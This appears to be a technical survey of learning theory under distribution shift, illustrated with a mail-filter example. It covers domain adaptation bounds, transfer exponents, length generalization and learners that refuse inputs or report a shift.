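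At the end of an epoch, the half with the grid contains far more grid points than earlier random points. The nearest neighbour of almost any new point there is a grid point, which has the wrong label. When random points return to that half, the nearest-neighbour rule mislabels nearly all of them. The share of grid points in the sequence tends to zero, so a learner that ignored them would do well on this labelling.

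No learner that stops adjusting after its n labelled examples is consistent for every source that permits learning, at least when the domain is as rich as the real line. But Hanneke constructs a learner that succeeds for all of them by continuing to adjust as it sees later inputs, even without their labels. On an infinite domain, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a source permits learning, even with unlimited data, so one has to assume that it does.

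The theorem also doesn't protect a learner against a single move from P to Q if its labels stop before the move. A source that draws its first 100,000 messages from the internal mailbox and all later ones from the enquiries address meets the theorem's condition, because in the long run only the enquiries matter. A learner that receives labels for two million messages will have seen many labelled enquiries. But if the labels stop after 100,000 messages, the learner has only internal mail to learn from, and consistency is not a guarantee for any fixed n.

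### Testing on data that nobody chose to sample

A learner with data from P can remain ignorant about Q, and so can someone who uses such data to test a model. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) studies this problem for *passively collected* data, which a social system generates without anyone controlling what enters the sample. Film ratings are an example, since people mostly rate films they chose to watch. But a recommender system may need to predict how any user would rate any film. In Nickel's setting, Q therefore gives every user-film pair equal weight, while P favours popular films and active users.

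Unlike Wolpert, who allows every labelling, he assumes that the full table of ratings has *rank* at most k. That is, k numbers describe each user's tastes, k numbers describe each film, and a rating is the sum of the products of matching numbers. A user who has rated fewer than k films supplies fewer than k equations for their k unknown numbers, so even someone who knew every film's numbers couldn't determine that user's other ratings.

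The data might be sufficient in the *k-core*, the users and films that remain after repeatedly deleting every user and film with fewer than k ratings. The deletion must be repeated because each round removes ratings from the users and films that are left. Belonging to the k-core is necessary for a valid test, but not always sufficient.

The k-core shrinks quickly as k grows because most users rate very few items. Nickel calculates the share of users with enough ratings for a table of each rank, using figures chosen to match a data set of book ratings.

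| Rank of the table | Users with enough ratings |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

For his central result, he assumes that some users or films lie outside the k-core and that the true table is drawn uniformly at random from those that fit the data. Then, for squared error and several related losses, any estimate of a predictor's error under Q has probability 0 of coming within any fixed distance of the true error. This includes estimates that reweight the data to correct for the difference between P and Q.

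The figure of 0 depends on an unrealistic feature of the proof. No uniform distribution exists on an unbounded set of tables, so Nickel takes a limit over larger and larger regions. Almost every table in these regions has enormous entries, whereas real ratings run from one star to five. The finding that very different tables can fit the same data is sounder.

An experiment with the MovieLens data set supports that part without using unbounded ratings. Nickel computed 100 tables of rank close to 50 that fit the observed ratings almost perfectly and kept every entry within the rating scale. For a typical missing entry, two of these tables differed by 23 to 49 percent of the scale, depending on the pair. Because his procedure searched for tables that were far apart, these differences show how much tables that fit the same ratings can disagree, but they don't measure the error of a typical prediction.

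P may give every pair of user and film a positive probability, and enough data would then fill the table, so Nickel attributes the failure to a combination of shift and insufficient data. The failure also depends on the choice of Q. Few people need predictions for every film in a catalogue, and a Q that followed actual use would put more weight inside the k-core, where he accepts that valid tests are possible.

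He suggests directing new data collection at users and films just outside the k-core. A tester who needs only the average error can collect less data by drawing pairs at random from Q and obtaining their true ratings. With 1,000 pairs and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within about 0.043 of the true error with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the table's rank or the source of the training data. This is difficult in practice because some of those users would have to watch and rate films they would never have chosen.

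## Lower bounds when something is known about the shift

A density ratio bound B gives a lot of information about Q, and people who deploy a predictor often know less. They may have a set of unlabelled test inputs, or believe that one rule predicts well on both distributions, or know only that the test inputs will be longer than the training inputs. Each piece of knowledge rules out some shifts, and the adversary can choose any of the rest.

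### Training error, divergence and a joint predictor

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For every function h in a class,

error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + Δ + λ.

The term Δ is a *divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Any two functions in the class disagree with some probability under P and some probability under Q, and Δ is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs of functions. The term λ is the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that any single function in the class achieves, and the function that achieves it is the *best joint predictor*.

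The proof is short. Let g be the best joint predictor.

1. If h is wrong on a test input, then either g is wrong on it too or h and g disagree. So the error of h under Q is at most the error of g under Q plus the probability under Q that they disagree.
2. That probability is at most Δ more than the probability under P that they disagree.
3. Whenever h and g disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So the probability under P that they disagree is at most the sum of their errors under P.

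Adding these up gives the error of h under P, plus Δ, plus the two errors of g, which make up λ.

The counting rules from the two mailboxes illustrate the terms. The rule "at least two signs" has an error of 1 percent on internal mail and 40 percent on enquiries, and the rule "all three signs" has an error of 10 percent on internal mail and 5 percent on enquiries. The two rules disagree on messages with exactly two signs, which make up 11 percent of internal mail and 45 percent of enquiries. If no other pair of rules has a disagreement rate that differs more between the mailboxes, Δ is 0.45 − 0.11 = 0.34. If no rule has a smaller sum of errors than "all three signs", λ is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The bound on the error of "at least two signs" on enquiries is then 0.01 + 0.34 + 0.15 = 0.50, and its true error there is 0.40.

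A learner can estimate the first term from its labelled sample. If the class has finite VC dimension, the learner can also estimate Δ from unlabelled inputs from both distributions. Estimating λ requires labels from Q, which the learner lacks. This weakness is common. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) tabulate 24 groups of bounds and mark 16 as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

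*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a simpler version that replaces Δ with the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. It also replaces λ, which nobody can estimate, with the average difference between the two labelling rules, which is 0 under covariate shift. But total variation counts differences that no function in the class could detect, and it equals 1 whenever P and Q have no inputs in common, which makes the bound useless.

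### Why covariate shift and one small term are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift with either a small Δ or a small λ, but not both, does not guarantee low error on Q, even if the learner also has unlabelled inputs from Q.

One of their constructions interleaves P and Q. In the mail filter example, suppose internal messages have suspicion scores of 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, all equally common, and enquiries have scores of 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1. The class consists of the threshold rules. All internal mail is legitimate, and the enquiries are either all legitimate or all spam.

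Covariate shift holds in both cases because no score occurs in both mailboxes, so a single labelling function can cover both. Δ is at most 0.02, because two threshold rules disagree on an interval of scores, and the numbers of scores of each kind in any interval differ by at most one in fifty. But the learner receives the same data whether or not the enquiries are spam. Its errors under Q in the two cases add up to 1, so its mean error is at least 1/2 in one of them.

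λ, the total error of the best joint predictor, is the term that can be large. If the enquiries are spam, any threshold that flags most of them also flags most internal mail, and λ is 0.98. If they are legitimate, λ is 0. The learner cannot tell from the data which case holds.

The opposite case, a small λ with a large Δ, occurs when the internal mail in the earlier mailbox example is all legitimate and scores below 0.4, and every enquiry scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 makes no errors on either mailbox if the enquiries are spam, and a threshold of 0.7 makes none if they are legitimate. So λ is 0 in both cases, but the learner's mean error is again at least 1/2 in one of them.

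In the same paper, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues warn against *reweighting*, a popular remedy that gives each training example more or less weight so that the sample resembles Q. They describe pairs of tasks that look identical from the training data, but reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

Suppose, for example, that a learner can only flag every message as spam or flag none. Known senders write 70 percent of internal mail, all of it legitimate, and strangers write the rest, all of it spam. Strangers also write every enquiry, but no enquiry exactly matches an internal message. Without reweighting, the learner flags nothing. If strangers' messages get enough extra weight, it flags everything. Its error on enquiries then falls from 1 to 0 if the enquiries are all spam, but rises from 0 to 1 if they are all legitimate. This reweighting relies on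 the unstated assumption that strangers behave alike in both mailboxes.

### A perfect predictor and a density ratio of 2

These examples use distributions that don't overlap. Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the difficulty remains even with a small density ratio bound and a perfect predictor for Q.

The learner receives s labelled examples from P and t unlabelled inputs from Q, and the domain has N inputs. As Pagnoni and colleagues quote the theorem, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε under Q with probability at least 1 − δ if

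s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N) − 2,

even when no event is more than twice as probable under Q as under P.

The proof starts from the Left/Right problem. The domain consists of two equal halves, Left and Right, and the learner isn't told which inputs belong to which. P is uniform over the whole domain, with Left inputs labelled legitimate and Right inputs labelled spam. Q is uniform over one of the halves. So B is 2, and one of the two rules "flag nothing" and "flag everything" is perfect under Q. The learner only has to find out which half Q covers.

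An unlabelled test input helps with this if it also appears among the labelled examples, because its label then identifies the half. As in the birthday problem, s labelled and t unlabelled inputs form s × t pairs, each of which matches with probability 1/N, so matches become likely once s and t are both around √N.

The constants are easy to check if we make the halves slightly differently. Suppose we split the N inputs into N/2 pairs and flip a coin for each pair to decide which member goes Left. A labelled input then determines which half its partner belongs to but gives no information about other pairs. We then draw one more test input to evaluate the predictor, for a total of t + 1 inputs from Q. If none of these shares a pair with a labelled input, both halves remain equally likely, and the predictor is wrong on the new input with probability 1/2.

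A given labelled input and a given test input belong to the same couple with probability 2/N. The probability that this happens at all is therefore at most 2s(t + 1)/N, and the average mean error is at least

1/2 − s(t + 1)/N.

A learner that meets the guarantee has a mean error of at most ε + δ, so it needs s(t + 1) ≥ (1/2 − ε − δ)N. For a fixed s + t, the product s(t + 1) is largest when s = t + 1, so s + t must be at least √(2(1 − 2(ε + δ))N) − 1. This is larger than the quoted threshold by a factor of about √2, so the quoted constants are correct but not the best possible.

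With twenty warning signs, N is 1,048,576. For ε = δ = 0.1, the quoted theorem rules out totals below about 791 examples, and the version with couples rules out totals below about 1,121. These bounds have the right order of magnitude, since 2,048 examples of each kind produce at least one match about 98 percent of the time. For the 2⁶⁴ black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, the quoted theorem's threshold is over three billion examples.

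Most of these examples can be unlabelled. In the product s(t + 1), a large t makes up for a small s, and with 100 labelled examples the filter's learner would need at least 3,145 unlabelled ones. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which the number of labelled examples needed returns to its usual dependence on the VC dimension, and unlabelled examples meet the rest of the requirement. Unlabelled test inputs therefore provably help, which is useful where they are cheap to collect.

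Under Q the learner has to choose between only two functions, and a single labelled example from Q would settle the choice. Because of the shift, the learner needs about √N examples instead. Pagnoni and colleagues object that the theorem shows little about shift, because if Q were equal to P, the learner would have to learn an arbitrary division of the domain, which is already hard. They are right that this is hard, but their objection understates what the theorem shows about shift.

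The bound with Δ and λ is correct in this case. "Flag everything" and "flag nothing" disagree on every input, so Δ is 0. But each has an error of 1/2 under P, and λ is also 1/2, so the bound on the test error is 1.

Sometimes a lower bound can be computed from the data at hand. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) starts from the probabilities that each label still has at each unlabelled test input, given everything the learner has seen. It measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, in bits, and averages it over n test inputs to get a number U. With k > 2 labels, every learner's error is at least

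(U − t − 1)/log₂(k − 1),

with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nt²/(log₂ k)²), where t is now a margin that the user chooses. Suppose there are ten labels, all still equally likely at each of 2,000 test inputs. Then U is 3.32, and with t = 0.1 the error is at least 0.70 with probability 97 percent. (Guessing would have an error of 0.9.) The weak point is where the probabilities come from. They depend on how plausible each task was before any data arrived, and the data can't supply that.

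### When the training labels can be trusted

In the Left/Right problem, the function that is perfect under Q is wrong half the time under P, so training labels mislead a learner that uses them in the ordinary way. Suppose instead that one function in the class is perfect under both distributions, so λ is 0.

If a learner's mean error under P is at most d/m, its mean error under Q is at most Bd/m by the density-ratio inequality, so Bd/ε labelled examples are enough for a mean error of ε under Q. The class containing only "flag everything" and "flag nothing" has d = 1, so with B = 2 and ε = 0.1, 20 labelled examples are enough for a domain of any size, and no unlabelled examples are needed.

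The factor B is unavoidable in the worst case. The earlier lower bound for large samples used d − 1 rare inputs, each with probability 1/m. Q can make each of them B times as common if B(d − 1) is at most m. The sample still misses a given one with probability about 1/e, so the average error under Q is about B(d − 1)/(2em). The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of roughly 2e, or 5.4.

### Transfer exponents

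A density ratio bound is often too blunt. It looks at every event, although the learner only cares about the events on which functions in its class go wrong. Hanneke and Kpotufe, in a 2019 paper called *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, replaced it with a *transfer exponent*. In the realizable case, ρ is a transfer exponent if there is a constant C such that, for every function in the class,

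(error under Q)^ρ ≤ C × error under P.

When some function makes no errors under either distribution, a bound of B on the density ratio gives ρ = 1 with C = B. If two functions in the class differ only on inputs that P never produces, as with the QR codes, no finite ρ works.

By definition, a learner with a mean error of d/m under P has an error of order (Cd/m)^(1/ρ) under Q. For ρ ≥ 1, this is the best possible up to a constant. The lower bound comes from giving the d − 1 rare inputs a total probability of ((d − 1)/m)^(1/ρ) under Q. Every function that errs on some of these inputs still satisfies the inequality, and if coin flips set the labels, every learner is wrong on about 1/(2e) of that probability on average. If the learner also has n labelled examples from Q, Hanneke and Kpotufe's rate is the smaller of (d/m)^(1/ρ) and d/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

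For example, suppose the correct rule flags scores of at least 0.5 and enquiries have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that borderline messages are rare in internal mail, so that an internal score falls between 0.5 and 0.5 + r with probability 2r², and between 0.5 − r and 0.5 with the same probability. A rule whose threshold is off by r then has an error of r on enquiries and 2r² on internal mail, so ρ is 2 and C is 1/2.

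A learner that puts its threshold at the lowest spam score in a sample of 10,000 internal messages has a mean error of about 0.0001 on internal mail and 0.0063 on enquiries. Training on about 160 labelled enquiries instead would give the same error on enquiries. With 40,000 internal messages, the equivalent number of labelled enquiries rises only to about 320.

The density ratio is unbounded in this example because internal scores become increasingly rare near the threshold. The density-ratio inequality therefore gives no guarantee, but the transfer exponent still gives a usable rate.

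The exponent ρ can also be less than 1. Training data from another distribution can then be more useful than the same amount of data from the target distribution, because it can concentrate on the hard cases. If borderline messages are unusually common in internal mail, so that the probability of a score between 0.5 and 0.5 + r is √(r/2), then ρ is 1/2. One hundred internal messages then give an error of about 0.0004 on enquiries. The same error would take about 2,500 labelled enquiries.

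All this requires knowing ρ, which a sample from P doesn't reveal. Labelled test examples would help, but only if there were many of them. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies learners that face adversarially chosen domains and get some labelled examples from the test domain. With noisy labels, the number of training examples they need stays essentially the same until they have about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² test examples, which is enough to learn without the training data. For d = 50 and ε = 0.01, this is on the order of 500,000 test examples. Without noise, the dependence on ε improves to 1/ε.

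### Known transformations

Sometimes people can list the ways inputs may change, even if they can't say which change will occur. A photograph, for example, may arrive rotated, shifted or partly covered. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) describes such a shift by a set of *transformations*, each of which maps every input to another and leaves its label unchanged. The learner knows the set and must do well under every transformation in it. The set has to be limited to narrow down the possible shifts, because under mild conditions, for any two distributions on numerical inputs, some transformation turns one into the other.

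The learner tries every function in its class on every transformed version of its sample and returns the one whose worst error is smallest. The number of examples it needs depends on v, the VC dimension of the class of compositions, which first transform an input and then apply a function. With a sample of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε², the learner comes within ε of the best possible worst-case error with probability at least 1 − δ.

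Often v is no larger than d. If the transformations are linear, as image rotations are, and each function in the class begins with an arbitrary linear map, as in many neural networks, the first layer can absorb the transformation. The learner then needs no extra examples to be robust. For a finite list of transformations, v is at most d plus the logarithm of the list's length, up to a constant factor.

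At the other extreme, v can be arbitrarily large when d is 1. Montasser and colleagues prove that in such a case, for any k, the worst error after k examples can exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Their result covers only *proper* learners, which must return a function in the class.

The construction has 3k original inputs. For each set A of k of these inputs, one transformation moves all 3k inputs to new places that no other transformation uses, and a function h_A labels everything 1 except the new places of the members of A. The adversary picks a set A and makes the 2k inputs outside it equally likely, all with label 1. h_A makes no errors under any transformation, because the members of A never occur.

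After k examples, at least half of the inputs missing from the sample do occur, and the learner can't tell which. Whatever function it returns, the set belonging to that function contains, on average, at least k/2 inputs that occur. Under the transformation that matches the function, the function is wrong on these inputs, so the mean error is at least (k/2)/(2k) = 1/4. The published proof uses the transformation for A at this step, but under that transformation a wrong guess would produce no errors. The argument works with the transformation for the learner's own guess. Since the error never exceeds 1/2, the reversed Markov inequality gives a failure probability of at least 1/3, rather than 1/7.

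A learner that may return any predictor can avoid this failure by returning the one that always answers 1, which makes no errors. The sample contains all the information needed, and the failure comes entirely from the restriction on what the learner may return. In the no-free-lunch theorem, by contrast, returning a function outside the class doesn't help. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether learners without the restriction can do better in general.

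### When the inputs arrive in an order

A list of transformations doesn't help if the test inputs are of a kind that never appears in training. A model that learns to add five-digit numbers may fit every example and still fail on six digits. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, study this kind of extrapolation without sampling. An infinite domain is revealed in stages, such as all inputs of length 1, then all inputs of length 2, and so on. At each stage the learner sees the correct label of every input revealed so far and must identify the correct function on the entire domain.

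If the stages are fixed and the class is countable, a learner eventually succeeds by listing the functions in the class and returning the first one that fits the data. Each wrong function listed before the correct one makes a mistake that the learner finds at some stage. A single stage that works for every function in the class exists only if the class is finite.

If the order of the inputs can vary, then for any class with at least three functions and any number M, some order keeps every learner from identifying at least one of the functions after M inputs. There are only two labels, so at least two of any three functions agree on each input. The domain is infinite, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. An adversary can put M of those first, and the learner can't tell the pair apart after seeing them.

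For example, suppose the class contains three rules that flag messages with at least five, six and seven links, respectively. If the first million inputs include no message with exactly five links, no learner can use them to tell the first rule from the second. This result needs only three functions, whereas the classical theorem needs a class whose functions vary freely on many inputs. The order of the inputs doesn't depend on the learner, so the adversary can fix it before knowing the learner.

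The result requires exact identification, a strict standard. Yang and colleagues also prove a version for small errors under a fixed test distribution that gives every input positive probability. In that version, there is some ε > 0 such that, for every M, some order leaves every learner with an error above ε on some function. But ε depends on how often the two functions differ. If messages with five links make up 2 percent of the mail, the forced error is only 1 percent. The theorem therefore rules out a universal schedule for learning but does not show whether the remaining error is large.

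They conclude that a guarantee for longer inputs applies only to the order from short to long. It doesn't carry over to the same class of functions when the inputs go from easy to hard or from shallow to deep reasoning. Even if we limit the functions to those with a description of size s, a suitable reordering can make the required stage grow faster with s than any rate we name.

Two changes to the rules restore uniform guarantees. One is to keep giving the learner correct labels after training. If the Littlestone trees of the class have a maximum depth, a learner that is told the correct label after each prediction can limit its mistakes to that depth, whatever the order of the inputs. In the earlier example where exactly one whole number is spam, a learner that predicts "legitimate" until it meets the spam number makes at most one mistake, although it cannot work out in advance where that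 mistake will come, however many legitimate inputs it has seen.

The other is to show the learner only positive examples, from functions that share few positive inputs. Suppose the inputs are points on a grid and each function is positive on the points of one line y = ax + b. Two different lines share at most one point, so any two positive points identify the line, even though there are infinitely many lines.

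### How long the training inputs must be

When inputs are ordered from short to long, how long the training inputs need to be depends heavily on the class. Yang and colleagues review the results, many of which come from *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Ma and Li.

A *finite automaton* is a machine that reads a text one symbol at a time and has a fixed number q of internal states. If the correct rule is an automaton with at most q states, the labels of all texts up to length 2q − 2 determine it. Two such machines have at most 2q states between them. These states can be sorted into groups that no text of length 0 can tell apart, then no text of length up to 1, and so on. Once an increase in length splits no group, no later increase will. Starting from two groups, there can be at most 2q − 2 splits, so texts longer than 2q − 2 separate no further states.

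With ten states and a two-letter alphabet, all of the roughly 524,000 texts of up to 18 letters are both necessary and sufficient for the learner.

*Linear grammars* are somewhat more powerful. They can build texts outwards from the middle, so they can describe palindromes, for example. There are finitely many linear grammars of any given size, so for each size some finite length of training text is enough to tell the different ones apart. A learner that keeps receiving longer texts will therefore succeed in the limit. But no computer program can calculate an upper bound on that length from the size of the grammar.

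The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate such a bound. We could then test whether two grammars describe the same set of texts by calculating the bound for the larger one and comparing them on every text up to that length. If they agreed on all of these, they would agree everywhere. This would decide whether any two linear grammars are equivalent, which provably no program can do. The same argument works for any order in which a program can list the inputs, so the result doesn't depend on ordering texts by length.

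Under universal consistency, the vendor of a filter could not name a sufficient sample size because it depended on a customer's unknown mail. Here the sufficient length depends only on the size of the grammar, which the vendor may know, but no general method can calculate a safe length.

Researchers often study *transformers*, the type of neural network behind current language models, through C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can be turned into transformers. For one restricted version of C-RASP that corresponds to a single layer, the sufficient length grows at most as the square of the numerical precision. For the full language, according to Yang and colleagues, a 2026 paper proved that no computable bound exists, and for a part of it called positive C-RASP the length grows exponentially. These results concern exact agreement on texts of every length. Other work asks only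 for approximate agreement on longer inputs and obtains finite bounds under conditions on the size and precision of the network's parameters.

### Assumptions and what they buy

In the table, "mean error" is the error under Q, m is the number of labelled training examples and N is the size of the domain.

| What is known | Guarantee | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift and a small Δ | None | Mean error of 1/2 in some cases, at any m |
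| Covariate shift and a small λ | None | Mean error of 1/2 in some cases, at any m |
| Both Δ and λ | Error at most the training-distribution error + Δ + λ | Mean error of Δ/2 in some cases, even with λ = 0 |
| B = 2 and a perfect predictor for Q only | In the Left/Right problem, about √N examples of each kind are enough | At least about √N examples in total |
| B and one perfect predictor for both P and Q | Mean error at most Bd/m | About B(d − 1)/(2em) |
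| A transfer exponent ρ ≥ 1 and one perfect predictor for both | Error of order (d/m)^(1/ρ) | The same order |
| A known set of transformations | Excess error of order √((v + log(1/δ))/m) | For proper learners only, error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/3 at m = k, for some class with d = 1 and v ≥ k |
| At least three functions on an infinite domain, inputs in an unknown order | Eventual identification if the class is countable | No number of inputs is enough for every order |
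| Automata with q states, all texts up to a given length | Exact identification at length 2q − 2 | None given here |
| Linear grammars of a given size, all texts up to a given length | Exact identification at some finite length | No program can calculate a bound on that length |

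## Learners that may decline to answer or report a shift

The lower bounds so far apply to learners whose predictors must label every input. A mail filter could instead leave some messages for a person to sort. If it declines to label the QR messages, which never reached the internal mailbox, it makes no errors on them.

### Wrong answers under Q, refusals under P

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, built a model of learning around this option. The learner receives m labelled examples from P and m unlabelled inputs from Q, where P and Q may be any two distributions. One function from a known class labels both without error. The learner returns a predictor together with a set of inputs to refuse, and it must keep two quantities small:

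- wrong answers under Q, the probability that the learner accepts an input from Q and gives it the wrong label
- refusals under P, the probability that it refuses an input from P

A learner *PQ-learns* the class if, for every P, every Q and every function in the class, the two add up to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Refusals are counted under P, even though the filter will be used on Q, because no learner can guarantee a low refusal rate under Q. Q may consist entirely of inputs whose labels the sample does not determine. However, the refusal rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If a filter refuses 1 percent of internal mail and the distance is 0.3, it refuses at most 31 percent of enquiries.

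The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to a learner that may refuse to answer. Suppose Q equals P and each input's label is chosen by a fair coin flip. When an input is missing from the sample, the learner can refuse, which adds the input's whole probability to the refusal rate, or answer, which adds half that probability to the error rate on average. The two rates therefore sum, on average, to at least half the expected total probability of the unseen inputs, so the guarantee needs a class of finite VC dimension d.

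### The algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues call their algorithm Rejectron. It works as follows.

1. Fit a function h from the class to the labelled sample.
2. Among the functions in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree, including future ones, and go back to step 2.
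4. Otherwise stop, and label the remaining inputs with h.

The correct function f always qualifies as a candidate in step 2, because it agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, and those inputs had not yet been refused, f would disagree with h there and the algorithm would continue, without needing to identify which candidate is f.

The algorithm refuses more than a fraction ε of the test inputs in each round, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. It never refuses a training example. A small number of functions from the class determine which inputs it refuses, so by a VC argument, a refused set containing no training example probably has low probability under P.

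With probability at least 1 − δ, refusals under P are at most ε* and wrong answers under Q at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2m)/m) + 8 ln(16/δ)/m.

For d = 50, δ = 0.01 and a million examples of each kind, ε* is 0.076. The theorem then allows refusals on up to 7.6 percent of P and wrong answers on up to 15 percent of Q. Without shift, the best mean error is of order d/m, which is 0.00005 here.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(d/m) on the mean of the sum, so much of this gap is unavoidable. To see why, suppose d = 50 and m = 10,000, with P uniform over 80,000 kinds of message and Q uniform over 2,000 of them. Exactly 50 of those 2,000 kinds, chosen at random, are spam.

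The sample misses each kind with probability 0.88, so about 1,765 of the 2,000 are missing. Refusing them all adds 1,765/80,000, or 0.022, to the refusals under P. Passing them all as legitimate lets through about 44 of the 50 kinds of spam, which adds 44/2,000, also 0.022, to the wrong answers under Q. Flagging them all as spam is far worse. More unlabelled inputs wouldn't help, since the learner may know P and Q exactly. The hard distributions change with m, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

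### When the filter refuses nearly everything

Suppose again that internal mail is all legitimate and scores below 0.4, while every enquiry scores 0.6. The learner considers only threshold rules, and h flags scores of 0.7 and above. A rule with its threshold at 0.5 agrees with h on all internal mail and disagrees on every enquiry. Rejectron therefore refuses to classify any message scoring from 0.5 up to 0.7.

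Both quantities are now 0, but the filter labels no enquiries. Refusing is still the right decision because the internal mail doesn't show whether the enquiries are spam.

Distance between P and Q doesn't by itself cause refusals. In the earlier example, internal scores run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the true threshold is 0.5. If every enquiry scores 0.95 and the sample contains any spam, every threshold rule that fits the sample flags 0.95 as spam, so Rejectron answers correctly.

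A wrong choice of class is more dangerous. In the earlier example of interleaved scores, all internal mail is legitimate. Suppose all the enquiries are spam. Once the sample contains every internal score, any threshold rule that fits the sample passes all enquiries except those with the top score. Rejectron then refuses almost nothing and is wrong on at least 98 percent of enquiries. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no threshold rule labels both mailboxes correctly.

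If all we know is that the best function in the class errs on at most a fraction η of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that its rates of wrong answers and refusals both stay below √(η/8). Even for η = 0.01, this bound is 3.5 percent.

The positive guarantee also covers an attacker who sees h and then chooses the test inputs, because the learner decides what to refuse only after seeing them. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of this learner on handwritten letters. They took letters that a classifier had misclassified and filled half the test set with thousands of near-copies. SelectiveNet, which sets its refusal rule without using test inputs, misclassified all the copies. Using a classifier trained to distinguish training letters from test letters to decide what to refuse gave few errors and few refusals at a suitable cut-off, but a user would have to choose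 that cut-off without test labels.

### The cost in computing time

Step 2 of Rejectron is hard because it requires finding the function with the fewest errors on a data set that perhaps no function fits perfectly. For many simple classes, nobody knows an efficient way to do this. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces this step with a *reliable learner*. For a mail filter, such a learner flags almost no legitimate mail and catches nearly as much spam as the best of the rules in the class that never flag any legitimate mail.

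The Slice-and-Dice algorithm trains an ordinary predictor and splits the domain according to its answers. Within each part, it uses reliable learners to pick out inputs that clearly come from Q and not P, and declines to classify them.

A four-point example shows why the split is necessary. The inputs are points in a plane, and each rule draws a line through the centre and flags the points on one side. P produces only the opposite points u and −u, while Q also produces the opposite points v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the learner must refuse to label v and −v. No rule can flag both, because every line through the centre puts them on different sides. After the split, each part contains only one point from each pair, and a line through the centre can separate those two points.

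Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that anyone who can PQ-learn a class efficiently can learn it reliably. PQ learning appears to be harder than ordinary learning but easier than learning with arbitrary noise. Rules that flag a message containing an odd number of certain signs are efficiently PQ-learnable, but nobody knows an efficient way to learn them from noisy labels.

Rules that flag a message when it shows every sign on a list are easy to learn without shift. An efficient PQ learner for these rules would also give an efficient PAC learner for *DNF formulas*, which flag a message when it shows every sign on at least one of several lists. Whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently in the PAC model is a long-standing open problem. The obstacle is computing time, since the number of examples required is polynomial in d in all these models.

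### Certifying low error or reporting a shift

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner make one decision about the whole test distribution. It again receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either accepts and returns a predictor for every input, or reports a shift. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must meet two conditions:

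- Soundness: if it accepts, the predictor's error under Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if Q equals P, it accepts.

Completeness imposes no requirement if Q differs from P even slightly, so the learner may report a harmless shift. Comparing P and Q in full is an impractical way to meet the conditions, because it can take a number of examples exponential in the number of features.

Their main method compares only *moments*, the averages of products of a few features. Suppose that under P each of the three warning signs appears in half the messages, independently of the others. Under Q, links and mentions of money always appear together. Each sign still appears in half the messages, so the averages of single signs don't change, but links and mentions of money now appear together in half the messages instead of a quarter. A test that includes products of two signs detects the change.

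The method works for classes in which every function lies between two low-degree polynomials whose mean squared difference under P is small. The squared difference of two polynomials is a polynomial, so if enough moments match, its average is nearly the same under P and Q. A low error under P then implies a low error under Q. The method requires strong assumptions about P, such as independent, normally distributed features, but none about Q.

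Some classes that are learnable without shift become much harder to learn when the learner must certify its error. An example is the class of *monotone* rules, under which adding a warning sign never turns spam into legitimate mail. With q signs and a uniform P, known learners take time exponential in roughly √q without shift, but one that must certify its error takes time exponential in q.

A PQ learner can also certify low error. If Q equals P, it refuses at most a fraction ε of inputs, so the user can accept its predictor when it refuses at most a fraction 2ε of a fresh batch from Q. Apart from estimation error, the predictor is then wrong on at most a fraction 3ε of Q, even if every refused input counts as an error.

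The reverse is harder, since a verdict on a whole mailbox doesn't tell us which messages to reject. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proves that the two models are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, when we assume nothing about P. Suppose a learner accepts 99 percent of batches of 1,000 inputs from P but only 98 percent of such batches from Q. If we replace the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time, some replacement must lower the acceptance rate by at least 0.001 percentage points.

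That gives a very weak test for a single input. The algorithm combines many such tests to divide the domain into regions. It declines to answer in regions that contain almost only test inputs and uses the certified predictors where the learner accepts. It can assign any label in regions that test inputs almost never reach.

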